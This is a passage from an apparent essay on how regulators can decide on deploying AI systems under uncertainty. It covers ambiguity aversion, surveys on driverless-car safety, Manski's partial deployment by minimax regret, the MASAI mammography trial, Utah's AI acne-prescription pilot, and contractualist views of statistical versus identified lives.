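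Al-Najjar and Weinstein also show that a person who avoids such reversals by sticking to her original plan will take sunk costs into account. Suppose the prizes are $10, and for $3 she can add yellow to whichever colour she bets on. Her best plan is to pay and bet on black, because black and yellow together have known odds. If she hadn't paid, she would have bet on red. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she faces the same choice between red and black whether or not she paid, apart from the $3 she can't get back. Yet she bets on black only if she paid.

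Defenders of ambiguity aversion have tried several repairs:

- Eran Hanany and Klibanoff let the person keep her original plan and, when news arrives, discard the probabilities that would make her abandon it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that her beliefs then depend on what she had planned to do, and not only on the evidence.
- Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restrict the theory to situations in which new information causes no reversals. The objection is that a theory of rational choice should also give advice in the other situations.
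- A person might accept that she will change her mind and avoid the information, much as a smoker throws away his cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein answer that the smoker can't reason away his craving, whereas she can change the way she handles uncertainty.

These objections are strong, but they don't apply to every decision. In the original running example, full deployment, partial deployment and waiting all do at least as well when the system is better as when it is worse. The lowest value of *p* is therefore the worst case, and a regulator who follows maxmin acts as if she believed that value. If a trial's accuracy is known, she will never refuse to see its results. The problem arises when the meaning of the new information is itself ambiguous, as with the two versions. A regulator can limit this problem by announcing in advance which results will lead to which decision, which is close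 to Hanany and Klibanoff's repair.

The critics' position also has a gap, because the standard theory doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) accept in *Rejoinder*. A regulator can use the theory to apply a probability of 0.7 consistently, but it doesn't explain why she should start from 0.7 rather than 0.4, and in the running example that choice determines the decision.

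### Mistake, preference or suspicion

Two studies suggest that ambiguity aversion is a real preference rather than just difficulty with complicated odds, though they don't show that the preference is sensible. Bosetti and two colleagues compared 84 professional actuaries with 125 students, in an experiment she describes in *Risk Experts Are Just As Afraid of the Unknown As Everyone Else*. The actuaries coped better with complicated odds but were just as averse to unknown ones. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti report a similar aversion among policymakers at the 2015 climate conference in Paris.

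Other evidence makes the preference look less stable. Machina and Siniscalchi cite experiments in which the aversion shrank substantially when people priced each bet separately instead of comparing the two.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people in laboratory experiments are misapplying a useful habit. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet or a used car often knows more about it than the buyer, so it makes sense to avoid deals with unknown odds. Chen's experiment in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* supports this explanation. When the odds were still unknown but nobody else could know more about them, people preferred the ambiguous bet.

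Ambiguity aversion may be a mistake when someone draws a ball from an urn, but it isn't obviously one when a company asks to deploy its own system. The company knows more than the regulator and may hide some of what it knows, as Cruise did. This justifies caution about figures that outsiders can't check, rather than about unknown odds in general, and a company can largely address this concern by releasing its data.

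### Whether a public body may act on it

A person who avoids a new treatment because nobody knows its odds mostly bears the consequences herself, but when a regulator withholds an AI system for the same reason, other people bear them. The regulator could reply that most citizens seem to share the aversion, and that a public body should respect what they want. That is a good reason to let people opt out of a system, but a weaker reason to withhold it from everyone, including those who would prefer the lower expected risk.

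Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA is far too averse to ambiguity, and that a regulator who can change her decision later should prefer ambiguous risks. Suppose the status quo kills 100 people a year. One new system will certainly kill 95 a year, and another is equally likely to kill 60 or 130, which also averages 95. Over ten years, the first kills 950. If the regulator can tell after a year whether the second system is good or bad, she can keep a good one, for a total of 600 deaths, or return to the status quo after a bad one, for a total of 1,030. The average is 815, lower than the first system's 950 because she can act on what she learns in the first year.

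Randall finds in *Ambiguity, learning opportunities and risk-neutral regulation* that a chance to learn can justify riskier decisions but gives regulators no reason to seek out ambiguity itself. He also finds that this effect shrinks and eventually disappears as the penalty for a bad outcome grows.

In practice, many agencies behave more like followers of maxmin. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser describe an agency with two estimates of a cancer risk, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. They say most agencies would use the higher estimate even if it were much less likely to be accurate. This habit biases the comparison between a new system and an old one unless the agency treats both the same way.

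The status quo can be ambiguous too. For example, Waymo and the insurance institute used very different human benchmarks for San Francisco. Suppose that in the running example, all we know is that people kill between 80 and 120 a year. With *p* between 0.3 and 0.9, the worst expected toll of deployment is still 109, but the worst toll of waiting is now 120. A regulator who follows maxmin should then deploy.

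That reversal depends on whether the system's figures, 60 and 130, are death counts or percentages of the human toll. If they are percentages, as most of Waymo's published results are, a higher human toll also means a higher toll for the system. At the lowest value of *p*, the system would cause 9 per cent more deaths than people do, whether people kill 80 or 120, so ambiguity about the status quo gives the regulator no reason to deploy.

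### How safe people want driverless cars to be

Stating the probabilities is one way to tell ambiguity aversion from other kinds of reluctance. Someone who still opposes deployment when told the probabilities are exactly 0.7 and 0.3 has another reason. For example, she may give extra weight to deaths that the system causes, or fear being blamed for them.

People may also feel betrayed when a product that should protect them hurts them instead. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) describes an experiment in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2 per cent chance of not working. The other had a 1 per cent chance of not working and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm itself. People preferred the first, although they knew all the odds.

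In three studies with 4,566 participants in total, Shariff and colleagues asked Americans how safe a driverless car would have to be before they would ride in it. The researchers stated the safety levels as facts, so ambiguity should have played little part unless people doubted the figures. They were looking instead for algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better, and for the effect of people's belief that they drive better than average.

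In the first study, 1,745 people gave the minimum share of an average driver's accidents that a taxi would have to avoid before they would ride in it. Half were asked about a driverless car and half about a human driver. Only 11 per cent would ride in a driverless car that was 10 per cent safer than average. The typical participant thought that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Bonnefon adds in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that 93 per cent considered themselves at least 10 per cent safer than the average driver. People who considered themselves safer drivers also required the car to be safer.

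People couldn't rate themselves worse than average on that scale, so the second study asked 896 people for rankings instead. The typical participant claimed to be safer than 76 per cent of American drivers. Fewer people would accept a driverless car than an equally safe human driver at every level of safety except the very lowest, where a few enthusiasts would ride in almost any driverless car. The question may have confused some participants because it explained safety as a percentage cut in the risk of death but asked for a ranking.

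The third study tested whether people would demand less safety if they thought less highly of their own driving. The researchers told half of 1,925 online workers that most people overrate themselves. Those workers ranked their own driving at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the rest. They became willing to ride with less safe human drivers, but the level of safety they demanded from driverless cars didn't measurably change. Across both groups, people wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent. Overconfidence therefore probably isn't the main reason people demand so much safety from driverless cars.

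The survey questions were hypothetical, and the third study took place in May 2018, two months after Uber's test car killed a pedestrian. Many Americans have since taken a robotaxi. Their willingness to ride doesn't refute the surveys, since Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is well above the 10 or 50 per cent that many participants found too low. A service only slightly safer than human drivers would be a better test of the survey findings.

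If people behave as their answers suggest, allowing cars that are 10 per cent safer would save fewer lives than the RAND figures indicate, because most people would refuse to use them. Kalra and Groves accounted for some of this in their early-release scenario. But weak demand is a poor reason to ban the cars, since people who distrust them can keep driving themselves, although they will still have to share the road with the new cars.

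## Deploying to some people first

A regulator who can't say how likely a system is to be better than the status quo can give it to part of the population. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, argued that when nobody knows whether a new policy is better than the old one, the decision-maker should ask how many people to move to it rather than whether to adopt it.

Manski illustrates the idea with x-pox, an imaginary disease that kills everyone who catches it unless they get the right one of two treatments. Nobody knows which one is right, and patients can't take both. If every patient gets the same treatment, either all of them live or all of them die, whereas if half get each treatment, half are certain to live. Investors avoid putting all their money into one company for much the same reason.

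### The share that minimises regret

Manski sets the size of the share with a rule called *minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. The decision-maker works out the largest regret each option could lead to and picks the option where it is smallest. In the running example, let *d* be the share of the population that gets the new system.

- If the system is better than the status quo, 100 − 40*d* people die each year. Full deployment would have cut this to 60, so the regret is 40(1 − *d*).
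- If the system is worse, 100 + 30*d* people die. Waiting would have kept the toll at 100, so the regret is 30*d*.

A larger share lowers the first regret and raises the second. The greater of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal:

40(1 − *d*) = 30*d*, so *d* = 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

The largest possible regret is then 30 × 4/7, or about 17 deaths a year.

| Share given the system | Deaths if it is better | Deaths if it is worse | Largest regret | Expected deaths |
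|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 130 | 30 | 81 |
| Four sevenths | 77 | 117 | 17 | 89 |
| A tenth | 96 | 103 | 36 | 98 |
| No one | 100 | 100 | 40 | 100 |

Splitting the population this way leads to about eight more expected deaths a year than full deployment. The rule doesn't take the probability of 0.7 into account, and would give the same split at 0.95 as long as the bad case remained possible. A regulator who trusts her probabilities therefore has little reason to use the rule. Manski shows that if each life counts equally, a planner who minimises expected harm will almost always give everyone the same treatment. Even a planner who squared death tolls before averaging them, to give high tolls more weight, would deploy the system to everyone in the running example. The case for splitting is much stronger when experts can't agree on a probability.

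### Raising the share as evidence arrives

The rule becomes more useful when a regulator decides repeatedly. In the adaptive version, which Manski proposed for drugs, she divides each new group of patients by the same rule, using whatever she knows by then. Suppose the evidence shows only that the new system would kill somewhere between *L* and *U* people a year, with 100 lying between them. The share that minimises the largest regret is (100 − *L*) / (*U* − *L*), and it changes as the range narrows:

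| Possible deaths a year under the new system | Share given the system | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 130 | 57% | 17 |
| 60 to 110 | 80% | 8 |
| 60 to 95 | 100% | 0 |
| 85 to 125 | 38% | 9 |
| 105 to 130 | 0% | 0 |

With new drugs, by contrast, only a small fraction of patients can get one before the FDA approves it, and then almost anyone can, as Manski notes in his slides *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*. He would let companies sell a limited amount while longer trials continued, and the FDA would raise the limit as the evidence improved. In an article with the same title, Manski (2009) argues that this would get good drugs to patients earlier and encourage the longer studies that might limit disasters like Vioxx, a painkiller whose maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

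The blog Healthcare Economist objects that limiting a drug's sale is hard to justify if the drug is beneficial, and that nobody should sell it at all if it may be harmful. This objection holds only if someone already knows which kind of drug it is. The blog's more serious objection is that longer trials would make drugs even more expensive to develop, and that insurers might not pay for a drug until it had full approval.

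A large share also produces better evidence than a small one. If a tenth of the population gets the system in the running example, it kills about 6 people in a year if it is better and 13 if it is worse. Because the number of deaths varies by chance, a regulator who expands the system after nine deaths or fewer will wrongly hold back a better system about 8 per cent of the time and wrongly expand a worse one about 17 per cent of the time. With four sevenths of the population, the expected counts are 34 and 74, and she will almost never confuse the two.

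Starting small isn't always the best plan, even when people learn from it. Suppose one year of use by a tenth of the population were enough to show whether the system is safer. Over ten years, starting with that tenth would lead to 746 expected deaths, while deploying to everyone and withdrawing the system after one year if it proved worse would lead to 729. The small start does better only if, after that first year, withdrawing the system from general use would take about two more years or longer. This is one reason it matters how hard a decision is to undo.

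### An option nobody would choose

The best-known objection to minimax regret, raised by the statistician Herman Chernoff in 1954, is that adding a bad option to the list can change which of the good options ranks highest.

Suppose a second company offers a rival system built on the opposite technical assumption. It would kill 200 people a year if the first system is good and 80 if the first system is bad. The expected number is 164 deaths a year, so nobody wants it. But in the bad case, the best available option now kills 80 people instead of 100. The largest regret from deploying the first system therefore rises from 30 to 50, while the largest regret from waiting stays at 40. A regulator who must deploy to everyone or no one would have deployed the first system before the rival appeared, but now she waits. If she can split the population, the first system's share falls from four sevenths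 to two sevenths, and the rival is still given to no one.

Manski answers in a 2011 article, *Actualist Rationality*, that a decision-maker wants a reasonable choice from the options she actually has, and needn't care whether she would have chosen consistently from some other list. That is reasonable for a person deciding alone but less reassuring for a regulator, because companies can add options to her list. A competitor could halve a rival's market by submitting a system that it never expects to sell. Comparing expected harm avoids this problem, because the figures of 81 and 100 stay the same whatever other options are on the list. A regulator who uses minimax regret should at least settle the list of serious options before she compares them.

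### Treating similar people differently

Splitting a population guarantees that some people get the worse option, possibly only through bad luck. Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, discusses the objection that a society may prefer to treat similar people alike. If the regulator draws lots, she treats people alike *ex ante* (before the draw), because everyone has the same chance of each option, but not *ex post*, once some have the system and others don't. Someone who cares mainly about *ex post* equality has to accept a risk that everyone gets the worse option, as in x-pox.

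Doctors who run randomised trials have faced a version of this problem for decades. A doctor should give each patient the treatment she thinks best, so it is hard to justify choosing one at random. One traditional answer was that she may do so if she has no idea which treatment is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman thought this condition too fragile to support a trial, because a hunch or the first few results would end it. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), he proposed a different test, *clinical equipoise*, under which doctors may randomise if experts as a group honestly disagree about which treatment is better and the trial could settle the disagreement. An individual doctor can take part even if she prefers one of the treatments.

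Freedman's test is hard to apply to an AI system that is probably better but unproven. If some experts give a probability of 0.9 that the system is better and others give 0.4, they disagree about which option to prefer, and a trial is acceptable. But if they all say 0.7, they agree that it is probably better, and the test seems to forbid leaving anyone with the status quo, even though their own estimate leaves a 30 per cent chance that the system is not better. Freedman's defenders could extend the test to cover disagreement about whether the evidence is strong enough to change normal practice. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody instead argued in 2003 that equipoise is the wrong test, because research differs from treating a patient and researchers' main duty is to avoid exploiting the people they study. Their view suits a regulator better, because she has no patients of her own and is responsible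 for people affected later as well as those in the trial.

Consent removes much of the difficulty when people can give it. A patient who knows her treatment will be chosen at random, and who can refuse, has little reason to complain if she doesn't get the one she wanted. But a driverless car also endangers pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. Giving the new system to everyone who wants it can also bias the evidence, because the volunteers may be younger or healthier than the people who refuse. Researchers avoid this by randomly assigning people who have already agreed to accept either option.

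A lottery seems fairest when everyone has an equal claim, which is roughly John Broome's defense of lotteries in his work on fairness. But claims are often unequal. Patients with a fatal disease and no good treatment have more to gain from an unproven system than healthy people do, so a regulator can reasonably start with them. Another option is to start where a mistake would do little damage. Starting with the people least able to object is much harder to defend.

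A lottery among individuals is impossible for robotaxis because everybody uses the same streets. A regulator could draw lots among cities, but cities differ in weather, traffic and road design, so comparing ten cities with ten others would give much weaker evidence than comparing two large groups of patients. Companies mostly apply to operate where it suits them. This may be sensible for safety, but it doesn't give residents an equal chance of the benefit, and regulators learn less about places where driving is harder.

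### The Swedish mammography trial

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the results of the three planned analyses of MASAI, a randomised trial of AI-supported mammogram reading.

The first analysis was a safety check on 80,033 women. With AI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They called back slightly more women for further tests with AI (2.2 per cent against 2.0), but the rate of false alarms was 1.5 per cent in both groups. The researchers concluded only that AI had not reduced detection, which was what they needed to know before continuing.

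In the second analysis, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. It takes this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm).

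The third analysis, which Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, contains the trial's main result. It required two years of follow-up for interval cancers to appear. The rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per thousand correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, too small a gap to confirm a reduction. The researchers had planned for this by testing only whether AI was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. They allowed up to 20 per cent more interval cancers, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 18 per cent.

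Some news reports were less careful. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. A trial with the Swedish rates would need almost 600,000 women in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a true reduction of that size. Britain's EDITH trial, with 660,000 women in total, would have about an even chance at those rates. Its chance may be better in practice because British women wait three years between screens, so more interval cancers will appear.

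Non-inferiority may still justify using the software. Radiologists are in short supply, and if AI matches the old method with 44 per cent less reading, a health service can use the saved time on other patients.

The extra detections are harder to interpret. AI found about 1.4 more cancers per thousand women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per thousand over the next two years. So roughly six in seven of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have been diagnosed before the next screen. Some would have grown and become more dangerous by then, and others might never have caused harm. The next round of screening should help separate the two, because cancers that AI found early will be missing from it. None of the three analyses measures deaths from breast cancer, which take many more years to count.

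An update can also make a trial's result less applicable. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, reports that version 2.1 gives its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older version. For interval cancers, the two versions are almost the same, at about 45 per cent. The newer version looks better if anything, but MASAI used the score to decide whether one radiologist or two read an image, so a health service that installs the update is no longer using quite the method that the trial tested.

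Manski's rule gives a rough guide to acting on the evidence so far. If a regulator considers only interval cancers and assumes their true rate under AI-supported reading lies within the confidence interval, 65 to 118 per cent of the old rate, applying the rule would mean giving AI-supported reading to about two thirds of women.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a medical AI with far fewer patients and no comparison group. On 5 October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an app diagnoses mild or moderate acne in adults and prescribes creams or gels from an approved list. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The app can't prescribe pills, and it has to turn away pregnant women and people with severe acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's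 plan for three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100, over at least four weeks | Two of them independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500, over at least eight weeks | One of them reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | They review a tenth of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician |

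To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement between the app and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the same checks, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports a single physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third.

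The first stage shows whether physicians accept the app's decisions while protecting patients well. One hundred cases are enough to catch a poor app but too few to show how good a decent one is. An app with a true agreement rate of 90 per cent would reach the target of 95 out of 100 only about one time in 17, but one with a true rate of 96 per cent, the figure Nolla reports from earlier cases, would miss it about one time in five. An earlier Utah pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic recommended prescription refills, suggests that the target isn't easy to meet. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the software's recommendations to renew in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

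Agreement with physicians doesn't show that the app is safe, though, because physicians can make the same mistake as the app or accept a suggestion they wouldn't have made themselves. The 95 per cent target also has no human benchmark, and two dermatologists don't always agree with each other. Utah could provide one with little extra work by publishing how often the two physicians who independently judge each of the first cases disagree.

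The state also requires that the app miss none of its "hard stops", the rules that make it turn a patient away. Few of the first patients will be people it should turn away, so a faulty app could meet this requirement by chance. If three of them were pregnant, an app that misses half of all pregnancies would still have a one in eight chance of catching all three.

The app's own errors can't reach patients until the second stage, so that stage is the first real test of harm. Physicians still see every case, but by then a patient may have been using the wrong cream for a week. In the third stage, the pilot relies mostly on patients to notice problems, which should work for a bad rash but won't work as well for a mistake that nobody notices, such as treating another skin disease as acne. If the app made such a mistake once in every thousand prescriptions, it would have to issue about 30,000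 prescriptions before physicians had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the mistakes in their monthly samples.

The pilot is easy to reverse, which makes its thin evidence more acceptable. The company has to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians must then resume approving every prescription. The state can end the pilot at any time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. However, Utah's approval may not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that the app may count as a medical device that needs FDA review.

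### How large a pilot has to be

The zero-failure formula used for driverless cars also gives the number of patients a pilot needs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a rare harm at least once. It is about three divided by the frequency of the harm. Seeing one case is enough if the harm hardly ever happens otherwise. If it also happens under the status quo, researchers need a comparison group and many more patients. The last column gives the number for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a system has doubled the usual rate:

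| Frequency of the harm | Patients needed to see one case | Patients needed in each group to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 |

If none of 500 patients suffered serious harm, Utah could rule out a rate of serious harm higher than about 1 in 170. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of appearing among those 500. This matters little for acne creams, whose side effects doctors already know well, but would matter a great deal for a drug that could kill.

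Utah's AI office says it is less willing to test a system when mistakes would be more serious and harder to undo. That protects the patients in its pilots, but a good record with acne is little evidence of how an AI would handle heart drugs. Detecting a doubling of a 1-in-10,000 risk would take 470,000 people, or about an eighth of Utah's population. No pilot of ordinary size is large enough to study harms that rare, so most of the evidence has to come from patients who use the system after the regulator has let it expand.

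## Statistical lives and identified lives

Before an AI system enters use, nobody can name the people it will kill or the people it will save. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished *statistical lives*, where deaths are expected in a group but nobody can say whose, from *identified lives*, those of particular people known to be at high risk. He thought the public would pay far more to save an identified life. In his example, quoted in *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki, 2018), strangers will mail in small change if a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to survive until Christmas, but hardly anyone will offer to pay if, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals will get a little worse and a few more patients will die.

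Philosophers often discuss the case of a trapped miner. In *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson imagines a man who will die in a collapsed mine without a costly rescue. The same money would pay for safety work that cut the risk of death for each of 100 other miners by almost one percentage point. Either option saves about one life, yet many people think the trapped man should come first. Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, whose 2015 definition Stefánsson quotes, call this the identified person bias. It is a stronger inclination to help, and avoid harming, people already identified as being at high risk than people who will suffer similar harm but have not yet been identified. Stefánsson keeps the word "bias" but does not mean it as a criticism.

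If the preference for saving identified lives over statistical ones is justified, it could count against an AI system, because we will be able to identify the people it kills but not the people it saves.

### The effect in experiments

Whether people have this preference is a separate matter from whether they should, and the evidence that they have it has weakened.

Early experiments seemed to support Schelling. Żuradzki describes one from Small and Loewenstein's 2003 paper, *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*. People gave more to recipients the researchers had already picked than to those the researchers would pick later, although the givers knew they would learn nothing else about them. Some psychologists had suggested that people respond to the share of a group they can save, and that an identified victim is a group of one. Small and Loewenstein doubted that this was the whole explanation.

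Later researchers found a much smaller effect. *The identifiable victim effect*, a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 studies, found a correlation of only 0.05, which accounts for 0.25% of the variation in how much people helped. The effect looked reliable mainly under narrow conditions, such as when people saw a photograph of a single poor child who was not to blame for their poverty.

Identifying a victim may have almost no effect on how much people donate. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, reports that Maier and colleagues (2024) failed to replicate a well-known experiment from 2007. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) found, in five studies with 7,996 people, that identifying a victim changed how people felt but not how much they gave. *New study screens charitable giving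 research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a review of replications by researchers at VU Amsterdam that reached a similar conclusion. The effect had failed to replicate in field experiments and in a study whose design a journal had accepted before anyone knew the results.

These are mostly studies of strangers giving small sums, so they provide little evidence about how an official would decide whether to withdraw a medical device. Żuradzki notes that researchers have less evidence on whether people are more reluctant to *harm* identified victims, though one study found that people object more to policies such as affirmative action when the individuals they disadvantage are identified. Still, a regulator who favours identified people can't assume that the public demands it, and needs to defend the preference on moral grounds.

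### Adding up deaths, or answering to each person

On the simplest moral view, a death is equally bad whether or not anyone knew beforehand whose it would be, so a decision-maker should minimise the expected number of deaths. In Stefánsson's mine, the two options are then about equally good, and saving one more life under either would make it the better choice. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler applied this reasoning to AIDS in Africa, arguing that a limited budget should go to prevention if that saved more people than treating those who were already ill.

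Critics object to adding up harms across people. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined Jones, a television station worker who is suffering agonising electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If harms add up, the annoyance of enough viewers would outweigh Jones's pain, and his colleagues should leave him until the match is over.

Scanlon's alternative, *contractualism*, requires an act to be justifiable to each person it affects, under principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* explains that a person can object to a principle only because of what it does to her, not because of its combined effect on many people. Jones has a much stronger complaint than any single viewer, so his colleagues should free him.

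This is clear enough when everyone knows what will happen, but less clear when someone faces a one-in-a-million risk of death. *Ex ante* contractualists judge the complaint by that person's prospects before the outcome is known, so a smaller risk makes the complaint proportionally weaker. *Ex post* contractualists judge complaints by the outcomes. If someone is bound to die, someone will have a complaint about a death, even if nobody can yet say who.

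### Frick's case for judging by prospects

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes an example used by Johann Frick, the main defender of the ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. If full health scores 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, a child's expected score is 8 with the first vaccine and 9.99 with the second. Anyone who cared only about that child would choose the second.

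The same is true of every other child, so Frick chooses the second vaccine for all of them, though about 1,000 will die. He can tell each family that the choice was in their own child's best interest. An ex post contractualist has trouble agreeing, because the second vaccine will almost certainly kill at least one child, and death is worse than a paralysed leg. The view therefore seems to require paralysing a leg of each of the million children.

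The ex ante view favours the identified person in mine cases. In Frick's version, the money could either rescue Jones, a trapped miner, or cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 others from 3 to 1 per cent, which would save two lives on average. Jones faces certain death, while each of the others would miss out on only a two-point reduction in risk. Since their complaints can't be added together, Jones comes first. Frick thinks an ex post contractualist would have to let Jones die, because two deaths outweigh one when the complaints are equally strong. Rüger replies that the chance of at least two deaths is only about 60 per cent, so an ex post contractualist could still rescue him.

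### Objections to both views

Rüger's own objection to Frick uses a third hypothetical vaccine, which works perfectly for 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 others because of their genes. If everyone knows who the 1,000 are, Frick's view forbids the vaccine, since each of them has a full-strength complaint. If the list of names is then lost, every child again has a 0.1 per cent chance of death as far as anyone can tell, and Frick's view permits it. Rüger can't see how losing a list could make that difference.

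This matters for medical AI because software may fail for a group of patients whom nobody has identified yet. In his version of the ex ante view, Frick excuses ignorance only when finding out would cost more than anyone could reasonably expect the decision-maker to spend. This is better than a crude version, under which a company could make deployment easier to justify by not investigating.

Rüger also argues that ex ante contractualism lets many small harms outweigh a death, which is what contractualists wanted to avoid. In one case, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will shoot either at one box of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at 25 boxes of thick glass, leaving those hostages alive but scarred, at 9.5 on the same scale. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are worth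 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Under ex ante contractualism, you should then let him shoot at the weak box and kill whoever is inside. Frick could fairly answer that every hostage would vote for this beforehand, but he would have to give that answer to a person who is already in the weak box.

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, describes an extreme case in which a lottery will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers at random. You can save those 800 or save Ted, a Californian who is otherwise certain to die. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 risk, so the ex ante view favours saving Ted. Frick accepts that his theory goes too far in such cases and that the overall loss of life should sometimes override it. Francis replies that if concern for the overall loss of life can settle the hard cases, the ex ante theory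 isn't needed for them.

Francis thinks the ex post view fails too. Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and the holder of the winning ticket dies. You can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. An ex post contractualist has to stop the lottery, because someone will almost certainly die. But if Bill were the only entrant and held one ticket, it would be fine to ignore his tiny risk and prevent the broken fingers, just as people drive to hospital with broken fingers even though driving slightly endangers pedestrians. Nobody in the big lottery is in more danger than Bill, so the ex post view can treat the two cases differently only by making each person's complaint depend on how many others are at risk.

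Francis concludes that a small risk of death should count against a certain death, and that enough small risks can outweigh it. Francis would prevent a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die rather than save 100 Texans from certain death, because the risk to the New Yorkers amounts to 800 expected deaths. When lives are at stake on both sides, this view comes close to counting every expected death equally.

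### Victims whose fate is already settled

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, thinks it matters whether a victim's fate is already settled, even if nobody knows who she is. In one of his cases, a government can stop a deadly comet in two ways. Bob Johnson of Florida would lose a leg if it used the first. The second would release dust over California, killing the one person in 40 million who has a particular genetic predisposition. Frick's view seems to favor sparing Bob's leg, since each Californian faces only a tiny risk. Steuwer disagrees because the person with the predisposition already exists and is certain to die if the dust is released, which makes her *doomed* and gives her complaint its full strength.

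If a truly random roulette wheel picked the Californian instead, nobody would face more than a one-in-40-million risk before the spin. The victim would be merely *luckless*, and Steuwer would allow the government to spare Bob's leg.

Victims of medical software can be doomed in this sense. If a mammogram program can't recognise a certain type of tumour, deploying it dooms some women who already have that type. Radiologists have blind spots as well, so keeping the status quo dooms other women. Road deaths depend on split-second timing, so their victims look more like luckless victims than doomed ones.

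This distinction depends on physics, which is a difficulty for Steuwer. If everything is determined in advance, every victim is doomed and the roulette wheel changes nothing. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it needs them.

### Giving more weight to low chances

Stefánsson defends giving priority to the trapped miner while still allowing different people's claims to be added up. He argues that an increase in someone's chance of survival matters more when that chance is low, much as a pair of shoes matters more to someone who has none. Rescue would take the trapped miner from almost no chance of survival to near certainty, while the alternative would take each of the others from a good chance to a slightly better one.

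Suppose the moral value of a chance of survival is its square root. Rescuing the miner is then worth 1. Raising another miner's chance from 98 to 99 per cent is worth about 0.005, so doing this for 100 miners is worth about 0.5, less than the rescue. With 200 miners the two options would be about equal. Identified lives get extra weight on this view, but enough statistical lives can outweigh them, as Francis's 800 New Yorkers would easily outweigh Ted.

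The view also explains why a lottery seems fair when two patients need the same kidney, since two half chances are worth more than one certainty. But if the value of a chance is its square root, the view also implies that giving two patients a 30 per cent chance each is better than saving one of them for certain, even though this saves only 0.6 lives on average. Stefánsson allows for a separate rule that saving someone for certain comes first.

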